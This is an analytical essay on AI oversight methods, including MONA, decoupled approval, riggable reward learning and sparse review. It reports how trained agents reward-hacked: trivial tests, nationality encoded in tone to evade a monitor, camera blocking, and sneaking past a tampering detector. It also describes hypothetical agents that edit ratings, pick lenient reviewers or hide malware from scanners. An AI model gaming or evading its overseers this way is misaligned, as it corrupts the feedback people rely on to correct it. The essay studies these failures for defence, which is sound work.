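Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Both methods can produce an agent that acts with foresight. In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish foresight that comes from the reward from foresight that comes from optimization. When it comes from optimization, training can find any sequence of steps that ends in a high reward, even one that nobody understands. MONA puts the foresight in the reward, so a step gets credit for its future effects only if the overseer sees why it should help.

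MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which is enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing, and that thing can affect what the agent is trying to maximize. An ordinary agent's action affects the next state, which affects the state after it, and so on up to the last reward, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. A MONA agent has a control incentive only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, because its objective contains no later rewards.

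Suppose the retailer's agent writes a reassuring note in March, and this makes the buyer approve the heaters in November. Ordinary training gives the note some of the credit for November's approval. Under MONA, the reward for the note depends only on what the buyer thinks of it in March. If the buyer likes the note for other reasons, the agent will still write it, and the buyer will still be more relaxed about suppliers in November. MONA removes the reward for influencing the buyer over time, but unlike the counterfactual reward function, it doesn't undo influence that happens anyway.

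The theorem also leaves the agent with an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by making a rater believe an action will turn out well.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the MONA agent is optimal if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn after each action. They show that if the approval instead equals the future reward that some expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the best next step by the expert's own estimate, which the expert doesn't always do.

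Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a shorter planning horizon always makes an agent safer, or that a longer one always gets it more reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and gets −91. Similarly, a MONA agent might take the first step of a reward hack because that step looks good. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks. That is plausible, but it depends on how often the first step of a hack looks good.

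### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial environments. In the two that used language models, both methods got exactly the same ratings at every step. They differed only in whether an early step got credit for later rewards.

In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated each test for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of the tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward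 was high, but it did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

It isn't obvious why MONA helped here. In a 2025 interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, the podcast host Daniel Filan pointed out that trivial tests are correct, so they should earn as much reward in the first step as good ones. Lindner replied that the rating model probably had a slight preference for thorough tests, despite its instructions, and that the team hadn't tried rating tests for correctness alone. He thinks such a preference is realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests odd. But it means the result depended on an overseer who at least mildly disliked the first step of the hack.

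The second environment involved loan applications. The agent summarized each application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the invented data, every applicant who deserved a loan was Welsh and every other applicant was English, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70 percent of the time.

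The ordinary agent got nearly every decision right without setting off the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through its tone. One applicant earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. When the application described a Welsh woman, the agent wrote in its summary that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities made the ordinary agent's decisions much worse, which confirmed that it was using nationality. The MONA agent's decisions hardly changed, and it scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

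The agent may not have learned the hidden signal to evade the monitor, though it looks that way. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signal. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The final score for correct decisions was apparently enough to teach it the signal.

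The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. But each box earns a point, so the agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. The approval was the reward that a well-behaved expert would go on to earn from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't help an expert who delivers only one box, so blocking earned no extra approval, and the MONA agent didn't learn to do it. In another experiment, an agent started out always cheating and stopped after MONA training.

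The researchers also tried planning horizons between one step and the full episode in Camera Dropbox. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but over a range of horizons it still did so without cheating. Lindner told Filan that the errors did less damage than expected. He acknowledged that random errors are a fairly easy test, because a human overseer is more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly.

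The team had also built an auction in which two agents could collude to keep prices low. With ordinary training, the agents never settled on collusion, so MONA had nothing to prevent. Lindner said the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't managed to produce them.

### When approval depends on what happens next

A developer might try to improve the approval by checking where an action leads. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen model, which training doesn't change, instead of asking a model how good the summary looked. The frozen model accepted or rejected the applicant, and the score for its decision became the agent's approval for the summary. This method is related to decoupled approval, which uses feedback about an action other than the one the agent takes.

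The reward hacking came back. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later self, but it learned that gloomy summaries made the frozen model reject applicants, so it wrote gloomy summaries of English applications. Ordinary training had begun in much the same way. At first, the ordinarily trained agent's summaries worked almost as well on a frozen model as on the agent itself. Later, that agent developed a signal it could read better than the frozen model could.

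So the way an overseer arrives at an approval matters a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways, roughly in order from the safest to the one that should earn the highest measured reward:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and asks whether the step would help | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
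| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | The overseer may misjudge the step |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | The forecaster may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting score | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack without realizing it |
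| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator, and uses the resulting score | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality, and calculates the approval from the final reward | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The frozen model is an example of the fourth method. The main MONA experiments with language models used the second.

Approval in advance doesn't have to be quick. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it could come from a forecasting tournament or thousands of hours of research, so the overseer could be as careful as Christiano's reflective Hugh. The agent could also explain its action before the overseer rates it, but this gives the agent another opportunity to mislead the overseer.

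Filan raised a harder problem about overseers who foresee only part of what will happen. An overseer who doesn't see that a step sets up a hack gives the step no special approval, and one who sees the whole hack disapproves. But an overseer who predicts the good result, and not the bad way the agent gets it, will approve of the step that makes the result possible. At the retailer, the agent might propose hiring an outside firm to find the cheapest heaters. The buyer can correctly predict that the firm will find cheap heaters without knowing that it will use forced labor.

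Lindner accepted that this could happen, particularly with a prediction market, but expected it to be rare when a person thinks through the steps. That seems too optimistic for business decisions. Managers routinely delegate work because they can predict the result without knowing how someone will achieve it.

### An overseer that has to learn

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from an expert that the researchers had trained on the correct goal, which a real developer wouldn't have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the expert with a learned overseer made of two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behavior, and the other the chance that it would lead to cheating. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

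| | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team had released, so they confirm what that data contains but are not an independent replication of the experiment. Only the last row is a new result. The agent in that row never cheated, but it also usually failed at the task.

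Heath trained the agents with learned overseers for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. The best result came from a run of 1,536 steps and fell far short of MONA's results with exact approval. With more training, the agent might learn the task, or it might learn to cheat. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack, so the zero in the last row is very weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

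### What the agent gives up

The obvious drawback is losing strategies like Move 37, whose value overseers don't foresee. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks the move shows that this loss is smaller than people assume. Lee Sedol thought hard about it when he returned to the board, and the commentators seemed to find some sense in it. A panel of experts with time to debate might have approved it. Some opening moves that Go programs discovered would be harder to approve, because they look bad until someone plays out the next ten moves.

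Filan suggested training a Go program with MONA, using approval from a program about as good as a strong amateur, and measuring how far the student surpasses its overseer. Lindner expects the gap to be large in many fields, because it is much easier to recognize a good research proposal than to think of one. The experiment would help test that view, and Go's exact scoring would make the result easy to measure.

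MONA's other drawback is that it doesn't address deception within a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote programs that just listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs, which is separate from MONA. Flattery can also happen in a single step. Lindner describes RLHF for chatbots as more or less MONA already, since developers usually train each response separately. MONA would therefore not fix the sycophantic and misleading answers that users and paid raters have rewarded.

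Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually do less harm, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the people checking it. Their argument depends on the size of a step. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent can't do catastrophic harm or start something that people can't reverse. For a research agent, that might mean an hour of work instead of a day. If a retailer treated each purchase as one step, that step could include a long negotiation, which leaves plenty of room for deception.

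In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended that developers monitor the agents of the time for reward hacking and fix each case as they found it, rather than use MONA. They worried about what happens when developers also train agents against the monitor. In their example, an agent that is supposed to make money discovers that it can send people ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. Further ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because compressing the code doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

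### Foresight or hindsight?

Liang and colleagues proposed the opposite of approval in advance and showed raters simulated outcomes before asking for a rating. Farquhar and colleagues object that such hindsight addresses single-step sycophancy but can bring back multi-step reward hacking, and they cite the frozen-model experiment as an example. For future systems much more capable than people, they would keep approval in advance and counter deception within a step with other methods, such as better tools for overseers.

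The experiment shows how hindsight can fail, but it was a particularly unfavorable case. The final score in the loan task rewarded discrimination by nationality, so any approval based on that score would reward it too. In the shopping study, the outcome was whether a product met the shopper's own requirement, which is much closer to what the shopper wanted. Foresight wouldn't have helped those shoppers much, because they couldn't see the features that mattered.

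Shah, one of MONA's developers, would also allow a little hindsight. In a discussion below the Farquhar and colleagues post, Shah recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action. An overseer might carelessly approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, and seeing the next screen would help prevent such mistakes. Shah considered this safe because the overseer sees only what happens right away.

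The disagreement is therefore partly about how long the overseer should wait. A day after the heater purchase, the retailer's buyer can see that the supplier has accepted the order. If the buyer instead waits until January to rate everything the agent did that year, they see a healthy profit on heaters and give some of the credit to the reassuring notes from March.

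## Does the choice of overseer remove the incentive to manipulate?

The reassuring notes are only one way for the retailer's agent to get better ratings without making better purchases. It has at least four:

- It can persuade the buyer within the action being rated, for example by leaving the director out of its purchase request.
- It can tamper with the record. The buyer rejects the heaters, and the agent, which can write to the ratings database, changes the 0 to a 1.
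- It can change what the buyer will want later, as the notes did.
- It can affect who the future judge is. If the agent also schedules reviews, it can send this supplier's files to the one buyer who never refuses anybody.

An action that includes persuasion or tampering can raise its own rating. Changing or replacing the overseer mostly raises the ratings of later actions, so training rewards it only if earlier actions get credit for those ratings. Myopic training methods such as MONA don't give that credit, whoever the overseer is.

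| | Persuasion | Tampering | Changing the judge | Replacing the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual overseer | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Spot-checked overseer | Open, but harder | Open | Open | Open |
| Reflective overseer | Open if the agent supplies arguments | Open through the ratings that train the predictor | Open, since reflection starts from today's judge | Open if the agent affects whose reflection counts |
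| Hypothetical overseer | Depends on what the judge sees | Closed in theory | Closed if the judge never met the agent | Closed in theory |

An agent could manipulate the actual overseer in three ways. It could mislead the staff through the screen it fills in for them, alter their ratings in the company database, or influence the staff or their replacements before they rate again tomorrow.

Random selection doesn't prevent influence that affects every review, and the notes reach all 50 senior buyers. The long delay that Christiano allows before feedback in *human in the counterfactual loop* also gives the agent's messages time to reach the buyer. Each review represents 100,000 purchases, so altering one rating matters more than altering one of the staff's 10 million ratings would.

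Christiano thinks every kind of oversight needs the system to "go along with it", because a flexible system would have many chances to bypass people. Designers must either make that impossible or, more likely, give the system no incentive to do it. Predicting the overseer adds another possible failure, which Christiano considers a minor problem. Predictions also require few enough resources to cover the detailed steps of a plan, including a step that edits the ratings database.

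The agent cannot edit a reflective verdict that has not been written down. But it learns to predict that verdict from real ratings, which it might be able to edit. The imagined reflection also starts with a buyer who has read a year of notes, which may already have influenced the buyer's judgment.

Only the hypothetical overseer can be defined in a way that blocks these routes, and different versions block different ones. Hiding the agent's answer from the buyer prevents persuasion, but the notes still have their effect. Approval in advance still lets the agent mislead the person who approves. The counterfactual reward function of Everitt and colleagues comes closest to blocking all four routes, but an agent that follows it may ignore real corrections.

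### An action that changes its own rating

Some protection against tampering comes from the way ratings reach the agent, with the same overseer throughout. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, treat tampering as an offset added to the true rating. In a simplified version of their model, the agent takes action $a$ and gets feedback on action $k$:

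$$\text{observed approval} = \delta(k) + c(a)$$

Here $\delta(k)$ is what the overseer really thinks of $k$, and $c(a)$ is the distortion caused by $a$, the action the agent took. In ordinary training, $k$ and $a$ are the same action.

Suppose the agent can act honestly, with a true approval of 1 and no offset, or tamper, with a true approval of 0 and an offset of 10. Under ordinary feedback it observes 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. The observed values include the overseer's lower approval of tampering, but the offset outweighs it.

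Decoupled approval separates the action the agent takes from the action it asks the overseer about. The agent draws the two actions independently from the same policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

| Action taken | Action asked about | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 |

If the agent tampers with probability $p$, questions about honesty get an average rating of $1 + 10p$, and questions about tampering get $10p$. Honesty is ahead by exactly 1 however often the agent tampers, because tampering inflates both ratings equally.

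The general proof is short. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to the feedback times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)$, the direction that makes action $k$ more likely. The average adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c(a))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)\big]$$

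The offset splits off into its own product because $a$ and $k$ are independent. Its second factor is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)\big] = \sum_k \pi(k)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(k)}{\pi(k)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi(k) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This leaves only the adjustment that honest feedback would have produced. If an agent has one parameter, the log-odds of tampering, and starts out choosing each action half the time, ordinary feedback raises that parameter by 2.25 on average, while decoupled feedback lowers it by 0.25.

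The offset cancels only on average, though. Single adjustments in this example range from −5.5 to +5, so the agent needs many of them before the small honest signal becomes detectable, and it needs even more if the offset is bigger.

### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large one, behind a locked door, is worth 10. Two blocks on the floor store each feedback value as the distance between them, so the agent can change its score by pushing a block.

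| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with true rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, but it still disturbed the reading in 6 percent of episodes. The decoupled agent disturbed it no more often.

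Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The approval agent learned from each action's own rating, so it had no reason to go looking for the blocks. It collected apples until it happened to pass some blocks, then threw one and went back to the apples. But the drop from 78 to 18 percent doesn't measure the effect of myopic training alone, because the kind of feedback changed too. The approval agents learned from the ratings of a network trained on the true rewards, which no real developer has.

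The penalty failed because an agent learned to evade the detector. The detector caught all the tampering by an agent it had not been used to train. But when the researchers trained an agent against it, that agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. Decoupling avoids this problem because it doesn't need to detect tampering.

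In 2020, tampering experiments involved agents pushing blocks around a simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a 2026 cybersecurity test in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, apparently to find the test's answer key.

The risk of manipulation depends heavily on how close the opportunity is to the agent's normal work. Uesato and colleagues think that myopic training may be enough if every chance to tamper is far from the path of a well-behaved agent. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) makes a similar point about reward hacking in general. A Go program could in theory win by hacking the computer it runs on, but ordinary Go training may never come close to that strategy. For an agent trained to hack, attacking its own sandbox is close to its normal work. And if a single "action"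 is an instruction that sets off hours of work, the agent can complete all the tampering in one step.

### When the distortion depends on the question

The proof assumes that the offset is the same for every question the overseer is asked. An agent that adds 10 to every score meets this condition, but persuasion usually doesn't, because a good argument for the heaters raises the rating of the heaters and not of everything else. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. They call an action self-aggrandizing if taking it raises the overseer's ratings of that same action.

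Suppose the offset of 10 now applies only when the agent has tampered *and* the question is about tampering. Questions about honesty then get 1 on average, and questions about tampering get $10p$. Decoupled training therefore favors honesty while the agent tampers less than 10 percent of the time, but pushes it toward tampering above that rate. At least in this small example, a well-behaved agent would tend to stay that way and a badly behaved one would get worse. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker form of their guarantee could hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

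Persuasion can also travel in the question itself, which seems to me a more serious gap than the paper's discussion suggests.

The buyer has to read a purchase request to rate it, whether or not the agent ever submits it. If the request leaves out the director, it misleads the buyer when they read it, and drawing the question independently doesn't prevent that. Saunders identified the same incentive in agents that explain their own actions, since a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating.

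Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder. The buyer has to judge purchases that the agent didn't make, without seeing what came of them.

### Letting today's judge rate the plan

Another approach is to have the judge rate a plan before the plan can affect the judge. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains this with a distinction by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximizes the output of its scoring program will edit the program, but if it scores plans with its current program, the plan to edit usually scores badly. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading (seizing control of one's own reward).

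In the hard problem, a person replaces the program. An agent that maximizes the person's eventual rating has a reason to deceive or brainwash them. If the person as they are today rates the agent's plans instead, a plan to brainwash them gets a low score because they don't want to be brainwashed.

Byrnes compares this to pride. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could please Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which makes him less inclined to go through with it. People sometimes behave like this, which is some evidence that a capable mind can work this way. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build an AI that does.

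Timing is essential. When Christiano's Arthur learns from ratings entered later, he has to guess whether Hugh will have been brainwashed by then, and either guess can be self-fulfilling. If Arthur expects to leave Hugh alone, he expects Hugh to rate brainwashing badly, which gives him a reason to leave Hugh alone. If Arthur expects to brainwash Hugh, he may expect the brainwashed Hugh to rate it highly, which gives him a reason to do it.

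Even with the right timing, a model trained to stand in for the overseer has to judge most plans, because an AI making many decisions considers far more plans than any person could inspect. The model also has the same gaps in knowledge as the overseer, so it may be unable to rate a plan that involves new technology.

### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to pursue while pursuing it. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, and the child may ask either parent.

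| What the child knows | What asking does |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not on which career | Reveals a fact that the child can't change |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin flip | May change the answer, but not the odds |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Lets the child pick the career by picking the parent |

In the last case the learning process is riggable, because the agent can steer what it will learn on average. A process is unriggable if the expected result is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions merely reveal them. In symbols, with $R$ for a possible goal, $h$ for everything the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ for a possible world, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

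$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the coin-flip parents show that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin decides whether the agent plays white and is rewarded for a white win, or plays black and is rewarded for a black win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The odds of each reward stay at 50–50, so the process is unriggable, but the agent still swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

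Riggable processes produce stranger behavior. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that gives a total of 9 instead of the 1 available from the father, although avoiding the penalty would score higher by either career's standard. In a grid-world version, the agent knows that both parents will say "doctor". It avoids them and goes straight for the money, because its goal is an even mix of the two careers until it asks. It scores 4.9 points by that mixed goal but −0.1 by the correct standard.

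The retailer's agent could behave the same way if it decided which purchases go to review. It would avoid asking about the heaters because it can already predict the answer. If someone else assigned the reviews at random, the agent could no longer choose which purchases are reviewed or pick a lenient buyer, but the notes would still have an effect.

Armstrong and colleagues' general remedy is to define the reward counterfactually. If an agent is told to maximize the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence that reward. If the reward will be written an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If the agent is told to maximize the reward people *would* have written had they never switched it on, it can still write its own message, but it gains nothing by doing so.

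Removing the incentive to manipulate means giving up a lot. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a retailer that wants to keep correcting its agent has to accept that the agent may be able to influence the corrections. A retailer that rules this out has to get a great deal right in advance, including the choice of judge. In the grid world, the researchers made that choice themselves by deciding that the mother's answer was the correct one.

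### Which moment's preferences should count?

Even a perfectly honest record doesn't settle which version of a person should judge. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Obeying the later request respects her current wishes. But if the assistant has spent months soothing her health worries because a relaxed Alice is easier to satisfy, it has partly caused her change of mind.

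They compare eight answers and find a flaw in each. The table shows six of them, and the first five roughly match arrangements already discussed:

| Whose preferences count | Similar arrangement | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Users rating as they go | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Raters looking back | Earlier objections count for nothing |
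| The person's at the start | A reward model trained once | Old preferences get locked in |
| Those the person would have had without the agent | A hypothetical overseer | The agent can't help the person improve on them |
| One privileged set | A reflective overseer | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version's, with a veto over anything worse than inaction | None of the four overseers | Often the agent may do nothing at all |

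If the judge is fixed at the start, the agent can't change the standard, because it can't alter the past, but it can still change the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An agent that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. With a hypothetical overseer, too, the agent can't change the standard but may still manipulate the real person to meet it.

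Myopic training, which shortens the agent's horizon, doesn't fully prevent manipulation either, because the agent then ignores the long-term costs of quick influence. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which raises engagement now but erodes the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

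Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without solving this problem. The comparison only partly holds, because friends don't usually optimize each other's satisfaction over millions of conversations, as an AI system can.

### Does a longer reflection protect the judge?

A reflective judge has time to notice that the director isn't mentioned in the purchase request, but also has time to read many arguments, one of which may be convincing but wrong.

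Suppose each argument has a 0.1 percent chance of permanently misleading the buyer. The risk is about 1 percent after 10 arguments and 63 percent after 1,000. If a misled buyer instead has a 1 percent chance of spotting the mistake with each further argument, the chance that the buyer is wrong at any given moment levels off at about 9 percent. Long reflection is therefore dangerous mainly when a bad argument also disables the checks that would expose it, like the viral answers that worry Christiano.

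This assumes that nobody selects the arguments to mislead. Suppose only one argument in a million would fool the buyer, and the agent tests 10 million of them against its prediction of the buyer's reaction. It will almost certainly find one, and showing the buyer that one is enough. If more careful thought makes such arguments 100 times rarer, the agent's chance of finding one falls to about 10 percent. But if the agent then searches 100 times as many arguments, it will again almost certainly find one. The outcome depends on whether the judge's scrutiny grows faster than the agent's search, and extra reading time alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

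The agent needn't intend to manipulate anyone. If it chooses the action with the highest predicted approval, it will tend to choose actions whose approval is mistakenly high. When the long reflection is only predicted, no real judge is present who might notice the mistake.

The debate experiments suggest that giving an opponent the same power to search is a partial defense. Participants in Carro and colleagues' study became more accurate after reading a debate but not after reading a single AI's case. The retailer could also have its buyers record one verdict after reading files assembled by other staff, and a second after reading the agent's argument. A colleague with access to the company registers could then investigate a random sample of the purchases where the buyer changed their verdict. If the first verdicts were usually better, the extra reading would be making the buyers easier to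 fool.

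## How rarely can an overseer be consulted before serious errors get through?

A random sample is only useful for mistakes common enough to turn up in it. With 100 reviews a day, the retailer can estimate its buyers' approval rate to within about a percentage point in a month. But suppose that one purchase in a million does serious harm, for example by funding forced labor. At 10 million purchases a day, the agent makes ten of these harmful purchases daily. Each has a 0.001 percent chance of going to review, so the number the buyers can expect to see each day is

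$$10 \times 0.00001 = 0.0001$$

or one every 10,000 days. By the time they see the first one, after about 27 years on average, the agent will have made about 100,000 of them.

Finding no harmful purchases in a random sample of reviews gives the retailer little assurance. If a share $p$ of purchases is harmful, the chance that $n$ random reviews contain none is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$. So after a month of 3,000 reviews without a harmful purchase, the retailer can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than one purchase in 1,000 is harmful, which still allows for almost 10,000 harmful purchases a day. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 3 million reviews without a harmful purchase, or 82 years at the same pace.

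Doubling the number of reviews only halves the average wait before the buyers see a harmful purchase. To see one a day on average, they would have to review a tenth of the agent's purchases, which would take about 500,000 people.

### When a mistake can be undone

Whether a 27-year wait matters depends on how much harm a mistake can do. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Ziegler divides the alignment problem in two, a division he credits to Christiano. BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Narrated* gives a version from the AI safety group Redwood Research. In a low-stakes setting, no single decision can be catastrophic, and the difficulty is judging decisions well enough that people stay in control over time. In a high-stakes setting with easy oversight, people can readily judge any decision, but one bad decision could be catastrophic.

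Suppose the one-in-a-million mistake is \$300 worth of phone cases that nobody wants. Ten such mistakes a day cost the retailer \$3,000. If a four-hour review costs \$400, the buyers' 100 daily reviews already cost \$40,000, and doubling them would only cut the wait from 27 years to 14. The retailer should accept the phone cases and use its reviews to find mistakes that happen more often.

A low cost per mistake is not enough for this reasoning to hold, because many mistakes can share a cause. If a change in the supplier data made the agent misjudge a million purchases in one afternoon, about ten of them would go to review and the buyers would soon notice, but by then the retailer might have bought \$300 million worth of phone cases. A setting is low-stakes only if the retailer can afford the combined cost of all the mistakes made before the correction takes effect.

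At the other extreme, *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. One example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 mph on a residential street and hits a pedestrian. If one forced-labor purchase were intolerable in this sense, reviewing every purchase afterwards would be too late, and the retailer would have to stop the purchase before the agent made it.

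### Regret

For mistakes that the retailer can afford, the theory of online learning gives a precise account of how many to expect. It measures an agent by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best strategy in some comparison group:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) \;-\; \min_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i)$$

Here $\ell_t(a_t)$ is the loss from what the agent did about purchase $t$, and $\ell_t(i)$ is the loss strategy $i$ would have incurred. If the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of purchases, its average loss approaches that of the best strategy.

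Christiano uses such guarantees in Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* to reason about AI that nobody has built yet. He wants to show that we could use an AI that predicts well to build one that behaves well, so he needs to define predicting well. The usual definition covers only new cases that resemble the training data, and real cases often don't. An online guarantee covers any sequence of cases, provided that the agent keeps getting feedback.

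Ratings of actions suit this approach because one rating tests all the candidate strategies at once. Once a buyer has rejected the heaters, the agent can tell which strategies would have bought them. Regret then grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies. If the agent had to try each strategy to find out how good it was, regret would typically grow in proportion to their number.

However, a limit on total mistakes doesn't determine when they happen. Christiano imagines a predictor that is far better than people at forecasting some trivial detail. Each time it gets the detail right, it gains a point that can offset a completely wrong answer to an important question, so its total score is still as good as a person's. At the retailer, such an agent could predict delivery times very accurately and misjudge every dishonest supplier.

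Christiano considers this behavior very unnatural. To rule it out, he suggests requiring the agent to do at least as well as a person who can consult the agent, since that person would ignore the agent's advice on the important questions. He calls this fix "unsatisfying", and it seems to assume most of what the retailer wanted to prove.

### What fewer reviews cost

Label-efficient prediction is the branch of this theory in which feedback is expensive. The standard method, in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction Learning and Games*, uses a biased coin much like Christiano's. The agent chooses among $N$ strategies at random, favoring those with better records. With probability $m/n$, it sees the correct answer and lowers the weight of each strategy according to its loss, which it first divides by $m/n$ to make up for the answers it didn't see. Over $n$ decisions with about $m$ answers,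 and with losses between 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most

$$n\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{m}}$$

For a retailer whose agent chooses among 1,000 strategies and makes 3.65 billion purchases a year, this gives:

| Reviews a day | Most the agent can lose per purchase, compared with the best strategy | Total over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 710 million |
| 100 | 0.019 | 71 million |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 7.1 million |
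| 10 million | 0.00006 | 220,000 |

Cutting the number of reviews by a factor of 100 makes the guarantee ten times worse. The number of purchases hardly matters, as with the estimate of the approval rate, and reviews can even become steadily rarer. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) shows that average regret can still shrink to zero if the number of queries grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

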